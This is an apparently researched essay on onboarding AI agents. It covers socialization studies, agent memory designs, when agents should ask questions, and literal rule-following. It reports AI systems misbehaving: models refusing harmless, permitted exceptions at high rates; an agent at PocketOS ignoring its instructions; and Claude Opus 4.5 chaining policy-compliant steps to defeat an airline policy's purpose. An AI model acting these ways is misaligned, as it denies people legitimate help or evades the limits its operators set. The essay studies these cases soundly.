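A company with 20 teams can give all its agents the same instructions, or it can let each team and user teach an agent their own ways. Employers face a similar choice with new staff. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a working paper by Van Maanen and Schein (1977; final version 1979), describes six pairs of socialization tactics, the ways an organization structures newcomers' early experience. The examples in the table include the Union City police and Wipro, an Indian company that runs call centers. *Breaking Them in or Eliciting Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) describes Wipro's training. The last column suggests the nearest equivalent for an AI agent.

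| Tactic pair | What the organization decides | Examples among people | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Whether newcomers start as a group | Wipro trains new staff in batches of 15 to 25; a lone hire joins a team in March | Every team uses one set-up, or each makes its own |
| Formal or informal | Whether newcomers train apart from experienced staff | Police recruits attend an academy; a developer gets real work on the first day | Practice tasks in a test system, or live work at once |
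| Sequential or random | Whether learning follows set steps | Wipro teaches English, then the customer's procedures, then supervised calls; an assistant does whatever comes up | Read access first, then drafts, then changes, or all permissions at once |
| Fixed or variable | Whether the steps have a timetable | Recruits spend six weeks with a Field Training Officer; an apprentice moves on when the boss thinks fit | Permissions widen on a set date, or whenever a reviewer is satisfied |
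| Serial or disjunctive | Whether an experienced member guides the newcomer | The Field Training Officer; McGregor refusing to advise Schein | The agent starts with an earlier agent's notes, or with none |
| Investiture or divestiture | Whether the organization affirms who the newcomer is or tries to change it | A university hires a researcher to continue her own work; an army takes away recruits' clothes and habits | The agent keeps its usual way of working, or follows a house style |

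In 1986 the management scholar Gareth Jones turned the six pairs into a questionnaire that later researchers treated as a single scale. At the institutionalized end, newcomers train together, away from the job, in a set order and on a timetable. They have a mentor, and the employer shows some respect for who they already are. At the individualized end, the employer mostly leaves newcomers to work things out themselves.

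"Individualized" is a misleading word here. As Cable and colleagues point out, Van Maanen and Schein imagined employers deliberately building on what each recruit brought to the job, but Jones's scale treats individualized socialization as an absence of structure. The scale also moves investiture to the institutionalized end. Studies that use it therefore compare organized onboarding with very little onboarding, so they don't show whether organized onboarding should be the same for everyone.

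### Structure helps, at some cost in new ideas

Two 2007 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, found that newcomers generally did better under institutionalized tactics. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, by Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, covered 70 studies, and the other, by Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina, covered 30 articles on tactics. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization* (2020), a summary of this research for child welfare agencies, describes the tactics' links with job satisfaction, commitment and intentions to quit as moderate, and those with performance and actual turnover as modest.

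*New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) updated the analysis with 183 samples. Institutionalized tactics as a whole had correlations of 0.24 to 0.40 (where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with four signs of adjustment: a clear idea of one's role, mastery of the tasks, acceptance by colleagues and a sense of fitting in. Serial and investiture tactics, the two that concern support from other people, had the largest correlations, from 0.29 to 0.47. A set order and timetable correlated mainly with a clear idea of one's role (0.43). Training newcomers together and away from the job correlated only weakly with task mastery (0.10).

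None of this shows that the tactics caused the adjustment. Researchers usually measure tactics by asking newcomers about them, and someone who is settling in well may describe the same training more favorably. QIC-WD warns that the field needs experiments before anyone can say a tactic works.

Structure may also have drawbacks. Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those who had experienced more institutionalized tactics reported less confusion about their roles, less stress and less desire to leave. But they also reported less role innovation, meaning they had done less to change how their jobs were done, and they rated their own performance lower than graduates with more individualized socialization did.

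An organization may not mind this trade-off in an agent. Few accountants want an agent to invent a new invoice format, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected some working code for ignoring their projects' standards. The trade-off would matter more to a team that had asked an agent to look for a better way of doing something, because a thorough briefing on the existing way might make the agent less likely to try another.

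### One hour at Wipro

Cable and colleagues ran one of the few field experiments on this subject. They studied new employees at Wipro, who answered calls from other companies' customers about things like airline tickets or printers. Indian call centers typically lost 50% to 70% of their staff each year. The work was stressful, partly because employers often expected staff to adopt a Western accent and manner.

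Between November 2010 and January 2011, the researchers assigned incoming batches of employees to different groups. The 408 people in the control group received Wipro's usual training, which focused on skills. Another 96 received the same training plus an hour about themselves on their first day. A senior leader talked about how working at Wipro would let them express themselves. They did a problem-solving exercise alone, wrote down what was unique about them and when they had been at their best, and then used what they had written to introduce themselves to their future colleagues. They left with a badge and two fleece sweatshirts with their own names on them.

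Another 101 employees spent the hour focusing on the company instead. A leader and a star performer explained why Wipro was outstanding, and the newcomers wrote about what made them proud to join it. Their badges and sweatshirts carried the company's name.

By the end of May 2011, 55% of the 605 employees had left. Compared with the personal group, whose members had talked about themselves, turnover was 47.2% higher in the control group and 26.7% higher in the company group. These relative differences imply that about 40% of the personal group left, 51% of the company group and 59% of the control group. After the researchers controlled for age, experience, location and the customer each person served, the personal group still had lower turnover than either of the others, while the company and control groups did not differ significantly.

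The researchers had customer satisfaction scores for only 97 employees, all serving one customer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the control group scored about 10 points lower than the personal group. The company group scored about 6 points lower than the personal group, but chance could explain that difference.

This effect is large for an intervention of one hour and two sweatshirts, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The researchers assigned whole batches, so the 96 people in the personal group probably came from only about five batches, and one good trainer or one friendly batch could have affected the result. The groups also served different mixes of customers, though the turnover result held when the researchers looked only at the two customers common to all three groups.

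Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, reported evidence of fraud in other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the Wipro study's three researchers. Gino denies committing fraud. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's collaborators describe who collected the data for their joint papers, both of her co-authors state that she was not involved in collecting the Wipro data. Cable adds that they still have that data and have reproduced the results. Gino did collect the data for a laboratory study in the same paper, and the two co-authors do not have it. The paper's explanation that newcomers stayed because they could be themselves depends on that laboratory study, so it is less well supported than the turnover figures.

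The experiment separates using the same process for every newcomer from giving them all the same content, which Jones's scale combines. Everyone in the personal group went through the same hour-long session and answered the same questions, but they gave their own answers. An organization could similarly brief its agents with a standard form that each team fills in for itself.

### Shared packages and separate memories

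The choice for agents is mostly where to keep local knowledge. An organization can put it in system instructions that every agent receives, or in shared skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It can also let knowledge build up in agent memory that belongs to one team or user.

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026), an opinion article in Harvard Business Review, recommends treating agents more like employees. Companies would give them defined roles and clear boundaries, introduce them gradually and evaluate them against set standards. This resembles institutionalized socialization, especially its sequential side, but the article doesn't test the proposal.

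*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), first published in March, gives a more detailed plan for shared skills. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, starts with a familiar cycle in which an agent breaks a convention it wasn't given, an engineer corrects it, and the agent breaks another. The failed attempts fill the context window, and senior engineers keep having to supply the same missing facts. If someone puts the correction into a shared skill, every other team's agent can use it.

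Each of Bakal's packages covers one coherent action and has seven parts. A package for changing the invoicing code would state the purpose, the steps, the tools to use, descriptive details such as who owns the package, the limits that apply, and what to do next. The seventh part is a validator, a script that checks whether the result meets the organization's standards without waiting for human approval.

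The paper's June revision reports that Yahoo deployed 87 such skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, and their answers did not differ significantly between business units. That is the result one would hope for from a standard package, but a survey this small could easily miss a real difference. The survey also measured how engineers felt about their work, not how often the agents followed Yahoo's conventions.

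The best evidence for keeping knowledge apart comes from *RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system for agents whose underlying model doesn't change. The system sorts each incoming task into a branch, a separate store of examples, rules and past mistakes from similar tasks. It gives the model relevant material from memory, and a program called a verifier scores the model's answer. Only answers that score well enough become examples for later tasks.

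The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with RIZZ, with two other memory systems, and without memory. AMem keeps linked notes in one growing store. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and strategies that an agent distils from past tasks and reads before new ones. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | No memory | AMem | ACE | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench (a stream of tasks with feedback) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 17.2 | 63.4 |
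| TRACE (a sequence of very different tasks) | 63.7 | 63.0 | 4.7 | 70.6 |
| LongMemEval-S (recall of earlier conversations) | 20.2 | 32.2 | 8.2 | 48.4 |
| τ-Bench (retail and airline customer service) | 35.2 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

ACE's very low scores do not show that lessons from one kind of task hurt performance on another, because its playbook grew beyond 130,000 tokens on StreamBench and eventually overflowed the model's context window on TRACE. On τ-Bench, which is a fairer comparison, RIZZ led ACE by only three points. RIZZ beat AMem on all four benchmarks, but unlike AMem, it uses a verifier to decide what to keep, so separate storage may not account for its whole lead.

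LongMemEval-S comes closest to testing an agent that remembers its user, since some of its questions are about the user's preferences. RIZZ more than doubled the score of the model without memory but still got less than half of the available marks.

RIZZ's branches follow the type of task, not the team, so these results do not make a case for giving every team its own memory. Two teams that do the same work under different customs could end up sharing a branch, and one team with varied work would use several. RIZZ also depends on a verifier that can score an answer immediately, but feedback in an office often comes late.

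One detail of RIZZ's design is still useful to an organization. RIZZ shares successful examples and rules between branches but keeps records of mistakes local, so that a failure on one kind of task doesn't discourage a sensible approach to another. The same caution makes sense for a team's notes. For example, a note not to use the reporting tool may help the one team whose data breaks it but mislead every other team.

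### When the company, the team and the user disagree

Suppose a product manager asks the coding agent on the 30th of the month to correct the rounding error in the invoices. The agent has three relevant passages in its context. The company's instructions require a second person to approve any change to billing code. According to the team's memory, nobody touches the invoicing code in the last two days of the month. The manager has saved a preference that the agent make small fixes immediately and not bother her with questions.

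Ranking these instructions by how specific they are goes wrong in either direction. If the agent always follows the most specific one, it puts the manager's preference first and releases the fix while the accountants are closing the books. If it always follows the most general one, it gets the approval right but will make mistakes elsewhere. For example, a company style guide may call for formal English when the team that supports a video game has good reason to write casually to its players, and the team knows better than the head office which style suits them.

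It works better to ask whom each instruction protects and who may waive it. The manager can waive an instruction that serves only her own convenience, but only the accountants, or someone responsible for their work, can give up their two quiet days. The approval rule protects the company and its customers, so neither the manager nor the team can set it aside.

Sorted this way, the three instructions conflict less than they seemed to. The agent can write the correction at once without asking questions, send it to a colleague for approval, and schedule it for the 1st. It should tell the manager about the delay. If wrong invoices are due to go out that night, it should ask the accountants for an exception.

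But the agent can reason like this only if the team's note contains enough information. "Nobody touches the invoicing code at month end" gives it no way to tell a firm limit from a habit. A second sentence, explaining that the accountants are closing the books and that the finance team can make exceptions, would make this clear. For limits with serious consequences, a script that blocks the change is safer than a written note, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions, as the agent at PocketOS did.

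Conflicts are harder to handle when the agent can't see them. If preferences are stored with the user and habits with the team, a manager who helps another team for a week keeps her preference for quick fixes, but the agent may not load that team's rule about the end of the month. It then has one clear instruction and no sign that a rule is missing. Memory that follows a user can also carry one team's private information to another.

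### What has no counterpart in an agent

Much of what socialization does for people may depend on how they feel. Researchers have long explained the benefits of structure partly by the anxiety of starting a job. Newcomers dislike uncertainty, so they look for information and welcome a clear programme. In the 2025 analysis by Bauer and colleagues, acceptance by coworkers correlates with job satisfaction at 0.42 and with commitment at 0.40. An AI agent may have nothing like this anxiety or commitment. It also does not quit, so Wipro's main result has no direct equivalent for agents.

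A clear role and mastery of the tasks are easier to carry over from people to agents, because an agent can do its job better if it knows what the job includes, whatever it feels, if anything. This gives some support to explicit roles and well-ordered instructions, but less to copying the tactics that had the strongest results among people. An agent benefits from a mentor mainly through written corrections, rather than the reassurance a mentor can give a nervous recruit.

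Socialization can make different people more alike. Cable and colleagues quote Van Maanen and Schein's comparison of some forms of it to a sculptor's mold, which can produce "remarkably similar outcomes" whatever goes into it. Agents that run on the same model are already similar, and most of their differences come from their set-up. Bad advice from a Field Training Officer misleads one recruit at a time, but a wrong line in a shared skill can immediately mislead every agent that loads it. A correction spreads just as quickly, but the risk is a good reason to put knowledge in a shared package only when somebody is responsible for checking it, and to leave the rest with the team that would notice an error.

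A company can also test the two approaches directly. It can give one agent the shared set-up and an identical copy the team's own notes, run both on the same 50 old tickets, and have the team judge the work without knowing which agent did it. Researchers who study human newcomers can't do this, because the same recruit can't go through two different first weeks.

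## When should a newcomer ask, and when do agents?

Newcomers learn an organization's ways partly by asking and partly by watching. In 1983 the management researchers Ashford and Cummings drew this distinction for the feedback people seek about their own work, and called the two methods inquiry and monitoring. Moring explains in *Newcomer information seeking* that someone who asks may look incompetent or annoying. Asking can also make a newcomer seem interested and responsible. Someone who only watches may misread what they see, and has to be near the right people.

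In 1991 the communication scholars Miller and Jablin divided these methods into seven tactics. Harrison (2014) describes each in *“What’s It Supposed to Be?” … “Cooked”*, a thesis about chefs on a television cooking contest. A newcomer can ask openly, hint at the question, or ask someone other than the obvious person. They can steer a casual conversation toward the subject, or break a rule on purpose to see how people react. They can also watch particular colleagues, or make sense of events by comparing them with earlier jobs.

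Pringle's *How do new employees learn workplace norms and organizational culture?* illustrates the tactics with leave requests, which she used to handle as an office coordinator. Someone who didn't want to ask their supervisor how to request leave could ask a coordinator in another city, chat with a colleague over lunch about vacation plans, or not log a request and see what happened.

Miller and Jablin argue that uncertainty makes newcomers look for information, and that the social cost of each tactic affects which one they choose. *An experimental study of newcomers’ information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* later identified five distinct tactics rather than their seven, but confirmed that newcomers' choices varied with social cost, the kind of information, and who had it.

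Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mostly by asking and everything else mainly by observing. They went to supervisors for technical matters, the demands of the role and feedback on their performance, and to peers for norms and social information. These patterns held over the six months. Information seeking was related to satisfaction, performance and intentions to leave. Bauer and colleagues found support for a model in which seeking information helps newcomers adjust, though newcomers who are settling in well may also find it easier to ask.

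The accountants in Morrison's study learned norms mainly by watching, which most agents have little opportunity to do. People who started remote jobs during the COVID-19 pandemic were in a similar position. Researchers who studied them report on Social Science Space that these newcomers had to ask openly about their tasks and reveal what they didn't know, because they had few other ways to find out. Many also met co-workers in person, despite the risk of infection. Agents can ask openly too, but they can't meet co-workers in person.

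### A rule for asking

Let *p* be the chance that an agent's default guess is wrong, *L* the cost of that error, and *c* the cost of interrupting someone. If the answer would prevent the error, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the coding agent has corrected the rounding error in the invoices and would, by default, release the correction immediately. It estimates a 0.1 chance that this is a mistake. If it is, the accountants and developers will spend 10 hours sorting out the damage. A question would take 0.25 hours of a colleague's time, including the time to get back to their own work. Releasing the correction without asking would take up an expected 0.1 × 10 = 1 hour of people's time, four times as much as the question, so the agent should ask. With these figures, it should ask whenever *p*, the chance of a mistake, is above 0.025.

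Now suppose the agent puts *p* at 0.01, because it has read nothing about the end of the month. The expected repair time from guessing is then only 0.1 hours, so the agent doesn't ask. It has applied the rule correctly to a bad estimate. If the true chance is 0.1, then over 100 such changes the agent will make about ten mistakes, causing 100 hours of repairs to save 25 hours of questions. Better reasoning about the tradeoff won't help, because the agent doesn't know there is an unwritten rule to ask about.

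Human newcomers have this blind spot too, but they know they are new, and in Miller and Jablin's account that uncertainty prompts them to look for information. An agent has to get a realistic estimate of *p* elsewhere. An organization could supply one in a context file by noting that changes to billing code often run into unwritten rules. This wouldn't tell the agent what the rules are, but it might be enough to make it ask.

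The question also has to be likely to reveal the missing rule. Asking how many decimal places the invoices should show is unlikely to lead a colleague to mention the accountants. If a question has a one-in-five chance of revealing the rule, its expected benefit in the example falls from 1 hour to 0.2 hours, and it is no longer worth a colleague's time. "Is there any reason not to release this today?" has a better chance, because the agent can ask it without knowing what the reason might be.

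### Gaps that agents notice

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much agents gain when they can ask questions. The researchers took tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. They chose tasks that agents could complete, or at least make substantial progress on, when given the full request.

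A language model divided each request into pieces of information and labeled each piece as goal, constraint, input or context. It also estimated how much the task depended on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces, favoring those that were important and hard to guess. They discarded any result that had become a different task, as when a request to find users aged 18 to 34 becomes one to find all users.

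This left 285 variants. In trial runs without the missing information, agents always failed 121 of them, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out the information for themselves on 70.

In the main experiment, each model attempted each variant three times without a tool for asking questions and three times with one. Another language model played the user. It had the full request but answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas, where a model succeeded if it completed the task in at least one of three attempts. Some scores for the full request are 100% because the researchers selected tasks that those models could do.

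| Model | Full request | Missing information, no questions | Missing information, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

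By asking questions, the models recovered between 43% and 67% of the success they had lost. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run but gained no more overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it gained less than half as much per question.

Results on the other benchmarks were more uneven. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, although it had already reached 79% without questions, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On TheAgentCompany, the five models gained only 4 to 7 points. Rates of asking ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the model and the work, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents ask in real offices. All five models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

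In LHAW, asking questions raised the models' success by 29 to 45 points on MCP-Atlas variants that were missing a constraint, whereas AM-BENCH estimated that answers added only 3 points when constraints were unclear. The term "constraint" has different meanings in the two studies. Many of the constraints in LHAW are details that an agent needs to do the work, such as what makes someone a "top" customer, so the agent can see that something is missing. The constraints in AM-BENCH are limits on what the agent may do, and a request still looks complete without them.

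Vague wording can also hide the fact that information is missing. Pu and colleagues found that agents often guessed confidently and wrongly when given a phrase like "the file", but deleting the reference altogether could make them notice that they needed to ask.

The researchers also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user, with 300 runs for each on MCP-Atlas. The model averaged 39.3% on partial progress when it couldn't ask.

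| What the model knew about the user | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 186 | 62.6% |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |

Compared with saying nothing about the user's availability, telling the model that its user was waiting to answer produced 80 more questions but raised its score by only 2.3 points. Telling it that the user was very busy produced 62 fewer questions and lowered the score by 6.6 points. A company can therefore reduce interruptions by adding one sentence to the instructions, but it may lose some questions it needed. This approach also depends on the agent recognizing when a guess would cause a failure, which it can't do if it doesn't suspect that a rule exists.

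### Training agents to ask

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which missing information matters most in software tasks. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified three times each, leaving out different kinds of information. They then tested an agent running Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, on 700 of these rewrites. It solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% with the full reports.

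The researchers then analyzed how its success depended on what each report contained. Error information, such as the error message or a record of where the program crashed, seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to make the change. A description of what the program should do instead seemed to matter less. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Most people who report a bug can share an error message, but few can explain the order in which the program runs its components. When agents asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the agents' success leveled off.

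Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions for the agent before it starts work. They rewarded the model for questions that were specific to the problem, answerable by the user, not already answered in the report, and about the more useful kinds of information. Given 250 incomplete reports, the agent solved 22.4% of the problems without questions, 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's questions, and 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's. With complete reports, it solved 41.6%.

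CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three reports, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. Without the reward for asking answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, little better than when it asked nothing. The researchers think questions users can't answer clutter the agent's context.

However, this reward would be a problem for learning unwritten rules, because the researchers counted a question as answerable only if the original report contained the answer. "Is there any reason not to release this today?" would usually fail that test, even though an accountant could answer it in a second, so this training could teach a model not to ask it. The simulated user in LHAW had a similar limitation. If the agent asked about anything other than the deleted pieces, the simulated user told it to use its best judgment.

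Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, published in October, train an agent on what its questions achieve. From the same point in a conversation, with the same user goal, the agent continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without that question. The difference in average results is the value of the question:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result without asking

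The agent can still ask other questions in the second case, so the difference measures only what this one adds. Suppose a traveler must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about them, but the question's value is zero because the answer can't affect the choice. If the agent asks when they need to arrive, the answer could decide which flight to take.

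A second model, the controller, learns to predict these values. The finished system asks the user the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. This is close to the rule *p* × *L* > *c*, but the estimate comes from observed results instead of the agent's own sense of how likely it is to be wrong. The estimate includes a cost for interrupting only where the benchmark sets one.

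The value of a question also depends on how well the agent uses the answer, which changes as the agent learns, so the researchers kept updating the controller during training. When they stopped updating it after the first stage, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

The method was tested mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 26.7% for the same model without training. It also judged whether a request needed clarification more accurately, at 84.0% compared with 77.5%. Several other leads were about two points or less, within the variation between training runs. Even after training, the agent often failed to ask about everything it needed. On one set of questions with missing information, it resolved every gap in only 35% of cases.

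Learning from results could help the agent that puts *p* at 0.01. If corrections released at the end of the month keep turning out badly in training, the controller can learn to ask first, even if the reason isn't written down. But the training environment would have to penalize those releases, so its builders would already need to know about the accountants' rule. CLEAT also chooses from a fixed set of things to ask about, and its users were all simulated.

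### Who pays for a question

An agent loses no face by asking, so it lacks one of the main reasons newcomers keep quiet. Pu and colleagues list three problems that remain: a question interrupts someone, it can hold up the work until they reply, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. The agent can often reduce the delay by working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Lost trust is harder to repair. After 20 trivial questions from an agent, a person may approve the next one without reading it.

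A wrong guess often hurts someone other than the person who would have spent time answering the question. The product manager who prefers small fixes without questions saves 15 minutes if the agent doesn't ask, but the accountants may lose 10 hours if it guesses wrong. An agent that learns when to ask only from her reactions will ask too rarely.

An agent that keeps no record of the answer may have to ask about the end of the month in every session, and after 40 questions its colleagues have lost 10 hours, as much as they would have lost to the mistake. If the agent records the answer, one question can also prevent errors in later tasks. Even the agent that puts *p* at 0.01 should ask if the answer will be useful for three similar changes, since the expected saving of 3 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.3 hours is more than the 0.25 hours the question takes.

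## What happens when an agent follows the written procedure literally?

When nobody is free to answer an agent's question, the agent often still has a written procedure to follow. But procedures rarely describe a job exactly as people do it. Safety researchers call the work described by procedures and managers "work-as-imagined" and the work people carry out "work-as-done". Erik Hollnagel, in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2017), traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams explain that the two terms let people discuss the difference without calling either version wrong.

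### Why people depart from procedures

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes mechanics who service airliners between flights. The right tool or part may be missing, the aircraft may be far from the base, and a plane with several faults may have to leave again within half an hour. The airline wants both punctuality and thoroughness, but the procedures don't explain how to achieve both without the right tools. So the mechanics improvise, teach one another what works and keep their own unofficial notes. Their supervisors believe that a mechanic's signature means the mechanic followed the procedures, but to the mechanics it means that they got the job done despite these obstacles.

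Procedures also can't cover cases that nobody foresaw. Dekker draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) treats plans as resources for action. A canoeist about to run some rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks. Once in the current, she has to respond to the water, and the plan helps mainly by putting her in a good position to do so. Dekker applies this to the checklist pilots complete before landing. A computer could carry out most of the items, but in 2003 no airliner had a fully automated version, because the right moment for each step varies from one landing to the next.

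Another anthropologist, Julian Orr, studied photocopier technicians at Xerox in the 1980s. According to a book chapter published by Works in Progress, Orr's *Talking About Machines* (1996) shows that technicians solved their most baffling problems by discussion and learned most from "war stories" about earlier repairs. In one case, a copier kept crashing and displaying an error code that pointed to the wrong fault, so the manual's instructions for that code were no help. The technician called in a specialist, who was puzzled too. The two ran tests and traded stories about similar machines until they traced the crashes to a short circuit in a part that applies electric charge. The technicians then had a new story about what that code could mean. (Xerox later collected such tips in a database called Eureka.)

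Geiger (2008), reviewing Julian Orr's *Talking About Machines*, highlights Orr's view that technicians maintain a relationship between themselves, their customers and the machines. A technician who follows the manual exactly but leaves the customer angry has therefore done only part of the job.

Work-to-rule strikes, in which workers stay on the job and obey every regulation, show how much output depends on these adaptations. The political scientist James Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protested by following the whole traffic code, which brought traffic in the city center to a halt. According to Dekker (2017) in *Malicious Compliance*, work normally gets done because of people's "effective informal understandings" outside the rules.

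An AI agent could have the same effect without any grievance. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a procedure that requires a manager's approval for expenses above $250. Such a procedure typically doesn't explain how to look up the manager's ID or which system handles the request, because experienced staff already know. An agent that has only the procedure must either guess or stop at the first gap.

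### One cent over budget

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025; revised April 2026). It uses ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a reason to depart from it, and varies the size of the departure in six steps. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has told you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. You have to decide whether to buy it.

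The researchers gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including o1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it. When a customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn, 72.7% accepted the return, although the policy required shirts to be in their original condition. People became stricter as requests departed further from the rule. Most would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but 90.6% refused to deliver one 15 miles outside it.

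The models mostly refused, whatever the size of the departure. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and departure size, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Asking the models to reason about ethics did little to change this. When GPT-4o was told to judge the $10.01 flour purchase by its consequences, it refused because the friend might be upset. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to only 40.6 percentage points. Further training on people's answers worked much better, as the table of average gaps shows.

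| Model | No extra training | Trained on yes/no answers | Trained on answers with explanations | Trained with explanations, tested on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 points | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 points | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that it is important to train models on people's reasons as well as their decisions. That holds for GPT-4o, which improved more with 50 explained answers than with 303 unexplained ones. But Gemini did slightly better with the unexplained answers, and the GPT-4o results cover only four or five scenarios because OpenAI's system rejected the training data for the others. The improvement on unfamiliar scenarios is more encouraging, since an organization can't collect examples of every exception in advance. A further test showed that the trained models' refusals varied with the size of the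 departure, as people's did, and that the models had not simply become more lenient everywhere.

The experiment may overstate how badly a rigid agent would behave at work, because it required a yes-or-no answer. A real shopper or agent could text the friend. The participants were also laypeople, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals might stick more closely to policy.

### Newer models

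Several 2026 studies bear on whether newer models are still so rigid, though none repeats this experiment exactly. These models seem to understand what rules are for. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025; revised August 2026) used rules such as a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and someone with filthy bare feet does the reverse. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 weighed both the wording and the purpose when judging whether a person had broken a rule. Their ratings typically correlated at about 0.9 with those of 115 people.

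A model may recognize a good reason for an exception and still not act on it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that were valid but had a justified exception. The models failed to help in 75.4% of these cases. In more than half of those responses, they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, although that count came from an automated judge and human reviewers thought it was too high. Some of this caution was reasonable, because helping a stranger evade somebody else's rule carries risk. But the models also failed to help in 59.6% of cases where a useful answer required no dangerous knowledge.

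*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) comes closer to the flour scenario. Its October study gave 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the job of shopping for someone with a stated price limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, the models almost never bought. When it was below the limit and the instructions were neutral or permissive, they bought 91% to 99% of the time, however close the price was to the limit. They also usually bought items they had been told were a poor match for the shopper's taste. By contrast, fifteen people who role-played the shopper withheld permission to buy without checking first in 37 of 63 judgments, even when everything about the purchase was favorable. The models respected the limit but treated a price below it as permission to buy, which the shopper had never given.

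Following a policy literally can also help a customer at the company's expense. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on an airline policy that barred changes to basic economy tickets. According to passages of Anthropic's report in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model noticed that passengers could upgrade their cabin and then change the upgraded tickets. It used this route to help customers in difficult circumstances. Each step complied with the policy's wording, but together they allowed the changes the policy was meant to prevent.

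### Testing agents on procedures

*SOP-Bench* (2025) measures how well agents carry out standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that companies write for routine work. It tested 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek R1, on procedures that experts wrote based on real industrial ones. *One Step at a Time* (2026) describes more than 2,000 tasks across 12 business areas. The best success rate in each area ranged from 57% to 100%. Newer models did not always do better. In one set-up, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%.

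These scores measure how well agents perform work-as-imagined. For the benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised the experts' procedures to make them more consistent and complete, and experts then checked the result. The revisions made the tasks easier to score, but they probably also removed gaps that an agent would find in a company's real documents.

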